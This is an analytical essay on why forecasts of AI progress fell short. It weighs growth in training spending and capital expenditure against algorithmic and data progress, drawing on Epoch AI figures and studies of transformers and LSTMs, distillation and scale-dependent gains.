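In 2012, researchers trained AlexNet on two gaming graphics cards in five to six days. By 2018, according to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the largest systems took 300,000 times as much compute, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. OpenAI said this was mainly because researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Spending was still small, as the hardware for the largest training runs of 2018 cost less than $10 million to buy.

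The table shows what happened next. The training costs are Epoch AI estimates in 2023 dollars, except for Minerva's, which comes from an earlier Epoch AI study.

| Date | Event | Money involved |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests in OpenAI | $1 billion |
| December 2019 | OpenAI publishes OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota | $4 million to train |
| May 2020 | OpenAI releases GPT-3 | $2 million to train |
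| October 2021 | Microsoft and Nvidia publish the language model Megatron-Turing | $4 million to train |
| June 2022 | Google's Minerva sets the MATH record | $3 million to train |
| August 2022 | OpenAI trains GPT-4 | $40 million to train |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5 | $5 million to train |
| January 2023 | Microsoft makes a larger investment in OpenAI | Billions of dollars |
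| July 2025 | xAI releases Grok 4 | $500 million to train |

These estimates include only the share of the hardware's value that each run used up, plus electricity in most cases. Cottier and colleagues found that estimates based on cloud rental prices are about twice as high on average, which is why other estimates put GPT-3's cost at $4.6 million.

When Minerva beat the MATH forecast, the most expensive known training runs cost about as much as OpenAI Five had cost two and a half years earlier, so the 2021 forecasters had no surge in spending to overlook.

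Compute grew over this period mostly because it became cheaper. PaLM, the model Minerva was built on, took eight times as much compute as GPT-3 but cost only about one and a half times as much. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about a fifth of the growth in compute. That share is probably too low, because Google makes its own chips and Epoch AI valued them at their estimated production cost, which lowers the estimated cost of Google's runs relative to OpenAI's. With the cost figures that teams in the 2022 tournament used, $4.6 million for GPT-3 and about $10 million for PaLM, the share is 37 percent.

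The dating argument rules out overlooked spending as the cause of the misses, but not overlooked compute. A forecaster in 2021 could still have overlooked an eightfold rise in compute that cost companies little extra. But the crowd in the forecasting contest expected compute to grow about that fast, which is evidence against this explanation.

ChatGPT, the product that made AI famous, did not require record spending either. GPT-3.5, the model behind it, used about as much compute as PaLM and cost only slightly more than OpenAI Five, so its budget would not have been unusual in 2019.

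GPT-4 is an important exception. Its training run cost about ten times as much as any earlier run on Epoch AI's list, and OpenAI trained it before releasing ChatGPT. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost $800 million to buy, twenty times the cost of the run, because the hardware kept most of its value after training. Someone must have committed that money by the summer of 2022. The spending came after GPT-3, which may well have encouraged it, but before the results that surprised the general public.

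### Capital spending after ChatGPT

Capital spending by the largest technology companies, meaning what they pay for long-lived assets such as buildings and servers, rose later than the cost of GPT-4. For each year, the table shows the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft beside the cost of the most expensive training run on Epoch AI's list that was published that year.

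| Year | Capital spending | Change | Most expensive run published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $143 billion | | $4 million (Megatron-Turing) |
| 2022 | $159 billion | +11% | $5 million (GPT-3.5) |
| 2023 | $155 billion | −3% | $40 million (GPT-4) |
| 2024 | $251 billion | +62% | $50 million (Llama 3.1) |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +66% | $500 million (Grok 4) |
| 2026 | up to $740 billion planned | +78% | |

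The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2023), part of a yearly review of company filings that also supplies the figures up to 2025. The companies' plans for 2026 come from Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026). Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows the same pattern, with a slight fall in 2023 and a steep rise from 2024.

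Total spending did not rise in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Microsoft, which hosted ChatGPT, spent 45 percent more than in 2022, but Google spent only 2 percent more and Meta spent less. Amazon's total is a poor guide because it includes warehouses, and the company had built far too many during the pandemic. But its cloud division, AWS, also cut infrastructure spending by 10 percent, its first such cut. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2024) describes the cut as odd, given how much Amazon was talking about generative AI. AWS then more than doubled its spending in 2024, to $53 billion, and raised it to $96.5 billion in 2025.

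Data centres take a long time to plan and build, so the decisions came earlier than the spending. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025) guesses that Microsoft sped up in late 2022, around the time of ChatGPT's release. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* says that Google's building didn't accelerate noticeably until more than a year after that release. Even allowing for the delay, most of the decisions behind the 2024 surge probably date from 2023.

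Google's guidance to investors suggests that ChatGPT helped cause the surge in spending, rather than only coming before it. In early 2023 the company expected to keep its capital spending flat that year. A year later it told investors to expect "notably larger" spending, so it changed its plans after seeing how people responded to ChatGPT. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, raised its spending earlier. John Dinsdale, chief analyst at the market research firm Synergy Research, also dates the boom to ChatGPT, telling CIO Dive that spending and new capacity had "ballooned" since its launch.

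Spending on AI grew faster in 2023 than the flat totals in the table suggest, but this growth also came too late to affect a result from June 2022. Microsoft's spending rose by almost $13 billion in 2023, while Amazon's fell by almost $14 billion, with much of the fall in warehouse spending. Platformonomics estimates that AI accounted for about $9 billion of Microsoft's total. Microsoft also rented chips from smaller companies, which doesn't count as capital spending.

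### Whether forecasters could have seen the money coming

The most serious objection to the dating argument is that training costs were already rising quickly before ChatGPT. If so, forecasters had a trend to extrapolate, and it matters little that the largest sums came later. Cottier and colleagues found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, OpenAI Five's $4 million in December 2019 would have grown to about $40 million by August 2022, almost exactly what GPT-4 cost.

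But Cottier and colleagues' data run to the end of 2023 and include GPT-4, so a forecaster in 2022 could not have known their result. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) uses only earlier data, from 124 systems published up to July 2022, the most expensive of which was Minerva at $3.27 million. Training costs had grown about threefold a year across all the systems, but only 1.6-fold a year since 2015 among the largest, which matter most for forecasting the best AI.

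The slower trend reaches only $80 million by the start of 2030. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament predicted about $100 million for 2030, slightly more than extending that trend would give. They may have followed the wrong trend rather than failed to notice one.

The 1.6-fold figure is doubtful. It came from only 25 large systems, and some of the earliest, such as DeepMind's Go-playing programs, were so expensive that later ones seemed modest in comparison. The estimate's 90 percent range ran from about 1.3-fold to 2.5-fold, which just includes the rate Cottier and colleagues found later. The study's best guess also departed from the trend line, putting the most expensive training run of 2025 at $380 million, with a range from $55 million to $1.5 billion. Grok 4's cost was fairly close to the middle of that range. So in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release but before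 GPT-4's, it was possible to foresee the spending of 2025.

Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 was public knowledge too. OpenAI (2019) said in the announcement that its research "requires a lot of capital for computational power". The investment was about 500 times what GPT-3 cost to train, and nearly 30 times the superforecasters' $35 million forecast for the largest run of 2024. Anyone who remembered the deal should have seen that OpenAI could afford to train a much larger model than GPT-3.

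This is a strong point about forecasts made in 2022, and it also limits the claim that results attracted the money. OpenAI did justify the investment by citing its field's results, listing an advance for every year from image recognition in 2012 to writing text in 2019. But those results were already years old by 2022, so a forecaster didn't have to predict any new breakthrough to know that the money existed. The forecaster couldn't tell from the announcement how much of the billion would go into any one model, or when.

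Heavy spending was imaginable before 2022. Cotra predicted in 2020 that there would be a $1 billion training run by 2025. OpenAI had argued in 2018 that it would be a mistake to be confident that fast growth in compute would stop soon. It noted that the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware, which left plenty of room for growth.

Others looked at the same growth and concluded the opposite. Within weeks of OpenAI's analysis, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that such fast growth would soon become unaffordable. In January 2022, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gave three reasons to expect a slowdown: training was expensive, AI chips were scarce, and very large models were hard to spread across many processors. It thought the slowdown might already have begun.

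CSET had good evidence that growth in compute was slowing. One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, only twice the 300,000-fold increase that OpenAI had reported two years earlier. At OpenAI's rate of growth, compute would have risen about a hundredfold in those two years. CSET expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and hardware from then on, and advised governments to invest in researchers rather than try to outspend rivals on computing power.

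CSET was right that the 2018 trend could not last, but it was wrong about what would follow. Its researchers had studied compute closely and knew what training cost, but they misjudged how much companies would be willing to pay. Closer attention to compute would not have prevented that mistake.

The companies were not much better at predicting their own spending. Google's flat guidance for 2023 did not indicate the later rise in spending. In October 2024, Amazon expected to spend $75 billion that year, but it spent $84 billion. In early 2026, the four companies planned to spend a total of about $645 billion that year, and by October their plans had grown by almost $100 billion.

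Once the surge was under way, extending the trend gave an accurate forecast. Epoch AI found that capital spending by the four companies and Oracle grew 72 percent a year between the second quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025. From that trend it projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the actual figure was $156.1 billion. The start of the surge was harder to predict, and the data available in early 2022 showed little sign of it.

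### One training run and total spending

The table of yearly spending also shows that total capital spending is a poor stand-in for training compute. The cost of the largest run jumped with GPT-4 in 2022, when total spending rose only 11 percent. Total spending fell slightly in 2023 and rose 62 percent in 2024, but the most expensive run on Epoch AI's list for 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1, cost only a quarter more than GPT-4. The next large jump in the cost of the largest run came in 2025, with Grok 4.

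Grok 4's $500 million is also only about 0.1 percent of what the four companies spent in 2025. Those companies don't build data centres just to train a single model, and Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the investment boom correctly and still known little about the size of the best model.

Spending by individual AI companies is a closer measure. Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about a ninetyfold increase. That includes compute for serving customers, and Anthropic would hardly need so much if its models had not attracted those customers. In this case, results brought in money, which then paid for further results.

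The list of training runs is incomplete because some companies published too little about their models for anyone to estimate the cost. The list is still a reason to treat the tournament's spending error with some caution. If costs rose 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million in August 2022, the largest run of 2024 cost a little over $300 million, and the superforecasters' forecast was too low by a factor of about nine, or eleven using the higher estimate of $50 million for GPT-4. If the largest run instead cost $50 million, like Llama 3.1, the forecast was too low by a factor of only 1.4. The true factor is probably somewhere between these, because the question included unreleased models, whose costs companies don't publish.

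### Which forecasts the dating argument covers

The argument is strongest for the forecasts that came due in June 2022. Minerva on MATH and Chinchilla on MMLU both beat the 2021 crowd's predictions before ChatGPT, Microsoft's larger investment and the sharp rise in capital spending. The cost of the largest known training runs had hardly changed since 2019, so overlooked spending explains little of either miss.

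Overlooked spending could have caused much of the miss in Hypermind's MMLU forecasts for June 2023. OpenAI trained GPT-4 at about the time the forecasters were settling on their predictions, and it spent far more than anyone had on a known model. But the budget was secret. Five months later, Epoch AI's study of training costs still listed Minerva as the most expensive known run, although GPT-4 had already cost about twelve times as much. Forecasters could have allowed for such a model, as Cotra did, but they could not have found it by tracking published figures more carefully.

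The argument also doesn't cover the tournament's forecasts for the end of 2024, since participants made them before the surge and the results came after it had begun. Even for these forecasts, the investment boom may have mattered less than GPT-4's budget. The known models of 2024 cost about as much to train as GPT-4, and many of the data centres that companies started building after ChatGPT's release were not ready in time to train them. The boom is more relevant to forecasts for 2025 and later, such as the bets on Olympiad gold, because by then companies were spending ten times as much to train models.

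The spending error in these later forecasts may have been a separate mistake, or it may have followed from low expectations of AI. Someone who had foreseen ChatGPT's success would probably have expected companies to invest more, so some of the spending error may really be an error about results. However, the link seems to have been weak, because the superforecasters in the tournament barely raised their spending forecasts after Minerva's score came out. At least part of their spending error was therefore a separate mistake, and that part counts toward the compute explanation.

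## How much progress came from better algorithms and data

A forecaster who had predicted all of this spending would still have needed to know how much companies could achieve with each unit of compute. Algorithmic progress kept raising that amount, and estimates of its rate range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. Compute explains nearly all of the superforecasters' error in effective compute if the lowest estimate is right, but less than a quarter if the highest is.

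### Two ways to measure algorithmic progress

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares algorithmic progress to productivity, which economists estimate as the growth in output that labour and capital don't explain. Similarly, researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the improvement in AI that training compute doesn't explain, so anything they fail to count as compute ends up in the estimate.

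The simpler way to measure this progress is to choose a score and track the least training compute that any model has needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this with AlexNet's score. The method requires few assumptions, but each trend usually rests on a handful of models. Epoch AI's 2026 review of the evidence gives an extreme example, in which GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models would give a gain of 5¹², or about 240-million-fold, in a year.

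The second way is to use data from many models to fit one equation that predicts performance from compute and release date. If newer models do better than older ones of the same size, the difference counts as algorithmic progress. This method uses far more data, but its accuracy depends on how well the equation describes the real relationship.

### The study of 231 language models

Ho and colleagues used the second method. They collected more than 400 language models and had enough information to use 231 of them, dating from 2012 to 2023. Their measure of performance was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options that remain when a model predicts the next word. Lower is better. They assumed that the prediction error, L (the logarithm of perplexity), follows this equation:

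L = a / (N × e^(gt))^α + b / (D × e^(ht))^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the error falls as models and datasets grow. The terms with g and h make each parameter and token more effective over time. Since compute is proportional to N × D, overall efficiency grows at the rate g + h.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of this equation and checked how well each one predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given perplexity halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain each year. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The largest advance they measured was the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It improved performance as much as using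 about 7 times more compute would have, and accounted for a fifth of the algorithmic gain since 2014.

The logarithmic split of growth rates attributed 42 percent of the progress to algorithms, but the study's own Shapley calculation attributed only 5 to 40 percent to them. The Shapley calculation compares pairs of actual models, and the result depends heavily on which pair is used.

| Older model | Newer model | More parameters and data | Better algorithms |
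|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| RNN (2012) | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) | GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |
| Transformer (2018) | Gopher | 87% | 13% |

The difference arises partly because the 42 percent comes from average trends over nine years. Developers began to scale up language models unusually fast around 2018, so compute accounted for more of the progress in the later pairs.

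The other reason is that the two calculations divide different quantities. The logarithmic split divides growth in effective compute, where a tenfold increase in parameters counts the same as a tenfold increase in data. The Shapley split divides the fall in perplexity, and in most of these pairs larger models reduced perplexity more than extra data did. By contrast, almost all of the algorithmic gain came from better use of data. But Anson Ho, who led the study and also wrote Epoch AI's review, reports that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of this gain from data to parameters, while the overall rate was much more stable.

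The 42 percent figure is therefore probably the better guide to the whole period. The Shapley figures are still good evidence that scale was the main cause of progress in the years just before the 2021 forecasts, at least in predicting text. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used the same approach in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* and found that algorithms had mattered roughly as much as compute in image recognition.

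### Estimates since 2024

Most newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale, estimates a sixfold gain a year. Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, tracked the least compute needed to reach each of several scores between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year in the median trend and nearly 60-fold a year in a weighted average.

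The table's last column converts each central estimate into a share of the growth in effective compute, assuming training compute grows 4.5-fold a year.

| Source | Efficiency gain per year | Range | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 42% |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 2 to 40 | 45% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | 54% |
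| Epoch AI's review | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 60% |
| Scher's overall guess | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 67% |

The range for Ho and colleagues is wider than in their original paper because it comes from a later calculation with updated data. The last two rows are personal judgements with 80 percent intervals, and Anson Ho acknowledges that the tenfold figure is rough and might change.

His guess is higher than the threefold estimate partly because it includes post-training, which most of these studies capture poorly or not at all. Companies publish too little about their post-training compute for a proper estimate. The review cites a 2023 study in which individual post-training techniques usually improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. Anthropic has put the gain from post-training at threefold a year, but called this an informal estimate and gave no reasoning. Leaving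 out post-training makes algorithmic progress look too slow. Benchmark scores can make it look too fast, because developers may tune models to do well on a test without making them equally better at real work.

Scher's figures measure how fast other developers can match a score that someone has already reached, whereas the forecasts of 2021 and 2022 were about record scores. Matching a score can be easier than setting a record, since a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, so the 16- and 60-fold rates are probably too high for judging those forecasts. One commenter called the method unreliable because the individual trends range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The same commenter suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, had driven the result, but the median stayed at 16-fold when Scher removed both.

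*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a separate estimate, based on prices, that better algorithms made it about 3.2 times cheaper each year to run a model at a fixed level of performance, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. That is close to the threefold training estimate, but the match may be a coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that prices fell mainly because companies trained small models to imitate large ones.

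### When some laboratories are better than others

Ho and colleagues used an equation that treats all laboratories as equally skilled at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this assumption can distort the result.

Suppose a laboratory with excellent methods trains a model on 100 billion tokens, a weaker one trains a model on a trillion, and the two models perform equally well. The equation has no term for skill, so fitting it to these results implies that ten times as much data makes hardly any difference. When models improve over the following years, the fit then attributes too little of the improvement to larger datasets and too much to the passage of time, which counts as algorithmic progress. If the laboratories with the most data also have the best methods, the opposite error occurs, and the fit attributes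 some of the benefit of their skill to scale.

It is hard to know which case is more common, but Whitfill found a hint that the first one applies. The exponent β was about 0.37 in experiments where researchers kept the methods fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by β, so a value nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. Correcting for this would reduce a gain of 2.7-fold a year to about 1.1-fold, and compute would account for more than 90 percent of the growth in effective compute.

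Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the models in their data. In Whitfill's simulations, where the true rate was 45 percent a year, a moderate link between skill and dataset size produced estimates of 16.5 percent or 93 percent, depending on the direction of the link. Anson Ho accepts that the objection could be "devastating" but still thinks the gain is several-fold a year, partly because different methods give similar estimates.

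### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

Comparing two models trained with the same compute avoids fitting an equation to hundreds of models. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download. According to the *gpt-oss* model card, training a larger version took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, and gpt-oss-20b took almost ten times fewer. If the chips ran at 35 to 45 percent of their peak speed, gpt-oss-20b used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the same as GPT-3.

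OpenAI used that compute very differently for the two models. GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion parameters for every token, while gpt-oss-20b uses only 3.6 billion of its 21 billion. The same compute is therefore enough to train gpt-oss-20b on about 14 trillion tokens, more than 40 times as many as GPT-3 processed.

The newer model, gpt-oss-20b, scores much higher than GPT-3 on MMLU. Epoch AI used the relationship between compute and MMLU scores in OpenAI's earlier models to estimate how much more compute GPT-3 would have needed to match it. The estimate implies a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year, or 40- to 4,000-fold over the five years between the models.

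Even this comparison is imperfect. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to reason at length before it answers, so it uses more inference compute than GPT-3 does. If it also learned from the output of larger models, its own training compute leaves out some of the compute used to create it. But OpenAI's earlier models improved through better methods as well as more compute, so the trend among them overstates the effect of compute and makes the estimated rate too low. Whatever the exact rate, growth in training compute explains none of the difference between these two scores.

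### Better data or better algorithms

A tenfold gain every year seems implausible if it comes from new algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies a gain of nearly a millionfold between them, but Epoch AI notes in its review that their designs are not that different. One possible explanation is that some improvements save more compute in larger training runs. Another is that most of the gain came from data.

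In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of the progress credited to algorithms came from better data. Developers trained early language models on web pages that nobody had sorted carefully. They have since learned to filter out poor text and add large amounts of synthetic data, which is text written by other AI models, often to teach a particular skill such as mathematics. Millidge points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's Llama 2, although its design and training setup are nearly the same. He also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which produce training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI laboratories.

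Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, shows how much compute the right training data can save. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of the performance of Google's language model BERT with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute. But the 3 percent excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT needed to learn from. Distillation can therefore explain much of the progress among small models but less of the progress in record scores. According to Epoch AI, some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast gains.

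Millidge says his argument rests more on experience than on detailed evidence, and he proposed testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data, with the same compute each time. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han ran a very similar experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 (GPT-2 to OLMo-2) with public datasets from the same years, and tested the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and newer designs helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. On a logarithmic scale, data supplied about two-thirds of the gain.

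Patel and Han chose the combinations themselves, so differences in skill between laboratories can't distort the result in the way Whitfill describes. They found a combined gain of only 1.57-fold a year, but their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 30,000 times less than GPT-3. They expect some design improvements to matter more in large models, and think careful filtering may matter less. They also left out synthetic data and post-training, so their figure is probably too low for the best models.

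Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small language model, gives a rougher estimate at a similar scale. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from software that makes better use of the chips, and 8-fold from data. These are quick guesses by someone who disclaims expertise in training language models. Excluding cheaper hardware, they imply a 100-fold gain, or 1.9-fold a year, with data contributing the most.

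### Evidence that compute matters most at the frontier

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) provide the best recent evidence for the compute explanation in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They analysed the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and concluded that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance among the best models.

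The method separates the effects of compute, release date and developer, and attributes the rest to the individual model. It measures performance in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, because a score can't keep rising by the same number of points as it approaches 100 percent. Multiplying compute by ten adds 0.79 to the log-odds.

Between Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6 percent, the log-odds rose by 2.5. The study breaks down the rise as follows:

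| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Algorithmic progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Difference between OpenAI's and Meta's methods | +0.3 |
| Features of the individual models | −1.3 |

On these figures, compute alone accounts for more than the entire improvement. But they depend on an outside estimate that OpenAI used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train GPT-4.5, roughly ten times the estimate for Grok 4. OpenAI has not published the number, and Mertens and colleagues call the estimate very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says only that the largest runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. If GPT-4.5 used as much compute as Grok 4, and nothing else in the calculation changed, compute would still account for most of the rise, 2.1 of the 2.5. Mertens and colleagues also repeated their analysis without the uncertain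 estimates and found that compute remained the main factor.

Using Llama 2 70B as the starting point is a bigger problem, because GPT-4 came out a few months earlier, was a stronger model and took about 25 times as much compute. Starting from Llama 2 therefore exaggerates how much compute grew at the frontier. If GPT-4.5 was the size of Grok 4, compute grew about 20-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The study finds that shared algorithmic progress over roughly the same period was worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute. On a logarithmic scale, compute then accounts for 60 percent of the combined gain and algorithms for 40 percent, almost the same split as Ho and colleagues' growth rates give.

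Compute also explains much less of the difference between models in general. Across all 809, it accounts for 32 percent of the variation in scores, the developer for 14 percent and features of the individual model for 47 percent. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. The study leaves out reasoning models, but when Mertens and colleagues added ten of them, progress at the frontier depended somewhat less on compute.

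### What this means for forecast errors

By Mertens and colleagues' figures, a forecaster who knew exactly how much compute would grow but expected no algorithmic progress would have made a prediction for late 2024 that was too low by 0.7 in log-odds. If the true score was 67 percent, the forecast would have been 50 percent.

Most forecasters expected some algorithmic progress, so the size of their mistake depends on how fast it was. The earlier comparisons of the superforecasters and Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year. The next table shows how compute's share of their shortfall in effective compute changes at other rates, still assuming that training compute grew 3.6-fold a year.

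| Actual algorithmic gain per year | Compute's share, superforecasters | Compute's share, Cotra up to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 80% | 38% |
| 3-fold | 61% | 24% |
| 10-fold | 36% | 11% |
| 50-fold | 23% | 7% |

The threefold row is probably the best guide to forecasts made in 2021 and 2022, because the higher rates include much of the gain from post-training in later years. If algorithmic progress was only 1.1-fold a year, as in Whitfill's first-pass correction, the superforecasters and Cotra both overestimated it, and compute explains the entire shortfall in their forecasts. That rate seems unlikely, since Patel and Han measured a faster gain even in very small models, and gpt-oss-20b improved on GPT-3 by far more than 1.1-fold a year would allow.

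Gains on the benchmark forecasters had to predict can also be much larger than the average rate suggests. On MATH, the smallest Minerva model beat the largest PaLM even without voting, so further training on technical text raised the score more than a fiftyfold increase in compute did. At Ho and colleagues' average rate, a gain of that size would take about four years, but Google published its PaLM and Minerva results less than three months apart.

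## Whether algorithmic gains themselves depend on compute

The calculations so far treat compute and algorithms as separate causes. Defenders of the compute explanation have a strong reply, which is that algorithmic progress itself depends on compute. A new method might save little compute in a small training run and a great deal in a large one. Much of the recorded algorithmic progress would then appear only because training runs keep growing. Researchers might also need experiments that use a lot of compute to find new methods. In either case, a forecaster who overlooked the growth in compute would also have overlooked much of the algorithmic progress.

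*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* illustrates the first possibility. Suppose developers switch to a better design in 2018 and then change only the size of their training runs until 2025. If the new design's advantage over the old one grows tenfold as the runs get larger, someone comparing models by year would record a tenfold algorithmic gain, or almost 40 percent a year, even though no algorithm had improved since 2018. Most estimates can't detect this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, for example, assumes the same gain at every scale and leaves a direct test to later research.

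### The transformer and the LSTM

The best evidence for such an effect comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. A transformer compares all the tokens in a passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

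They trained small transformers and LSTMs of various sizes on the same collection of web pages. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs had 1.6 to 20.5 million. GPT-3 was about 6,000 times the size of the largest of these models. They tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, separately for each design. They then compared how much compute the two designs needed to predict text equally well.

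At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At a lower error, which the transformer reached with roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, the LSTM needed 29 times as much. Extending the trend to the compute levels of 2017, when Google introduced the transformer, gives a ratio of about 77.

The gap widens because transformers benefit more from additional compute than LSTMs do. Some prediction error is unavoidable, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. Each tenfold increase in compute removed about 19 percent of the avoidable error for transformers and 14 percent for LSTMs, and this difference compounds as compute grows.

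Most other inventions showed no such pattern. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four later improvements to the transformer, the older version still scaled almost as well as the modern one. The gains from the four improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 3.55-fold saving, but the four together gave only a 1.33-fold saving.

The other large scale-dependent improvement was Chinchilla's balance of parameters and training tokens. Gundlach and colleagues worked out mathematically, without training any models, what the older rule of favouring parameters had cost. Their formula gives a saving of only 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, but 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² and about 11-fold at GPT-3's 3 × 10²³. (OpenAI gave GPT-3 fewer parameters than the old rule recommended, so its actual loss was smaller.)

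The table shows how the paper divides the 2017–2023 gain, extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. That is the paper's trend figure for notable models in 2023, far below GPT-4's compute.

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

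Two changes therefore account for 88 percent of the gain, and both help more in larger training runs. On a logarithmic scale, the total is about four-fifths of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated.

These figures come from the paper's November 2026 revision. In the first version, the two measured advantages were 6.3-fold and 26-fold, and the total exceeded 20,000-fold when extrapolated to about 10²³ FLOP. The first version's total for 2023 was 6,930-fold, roughly twice the revised figure.

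Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* used the first version to estimate how much progress would remain if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would have risen 155-fold from 2017 to 2025 instead of 21,400-fold, or about half as much on a logarithmic scale. It would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7, and almost all of that slower progress would have come from a single change, the move to transformers.

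### How far to trust the extrapolation

The LSTM experiments stopped at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures extend the measured lines by about five orders of magnitude. Small errors in the slopes therefore change the result greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25 percent in each direction, keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two main changes still accounted for most of the gain, so their large share is more reliable than the total.

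Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers but very little time on LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap. Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's review that the pattern might change at untested scales.

A bigger limitation is that the experiments left out data and post-training. In their experiment, Patel and Han attributed most of the gain in small models to data, and Ho thinks data explains recent progress better, since models have improved without much growth in training compute. It is also unclear whether better data helps more or less at large scale. Forethought cites a paper that found that filtering out poor text helps small training runs but can hurt when compute is plentiful.

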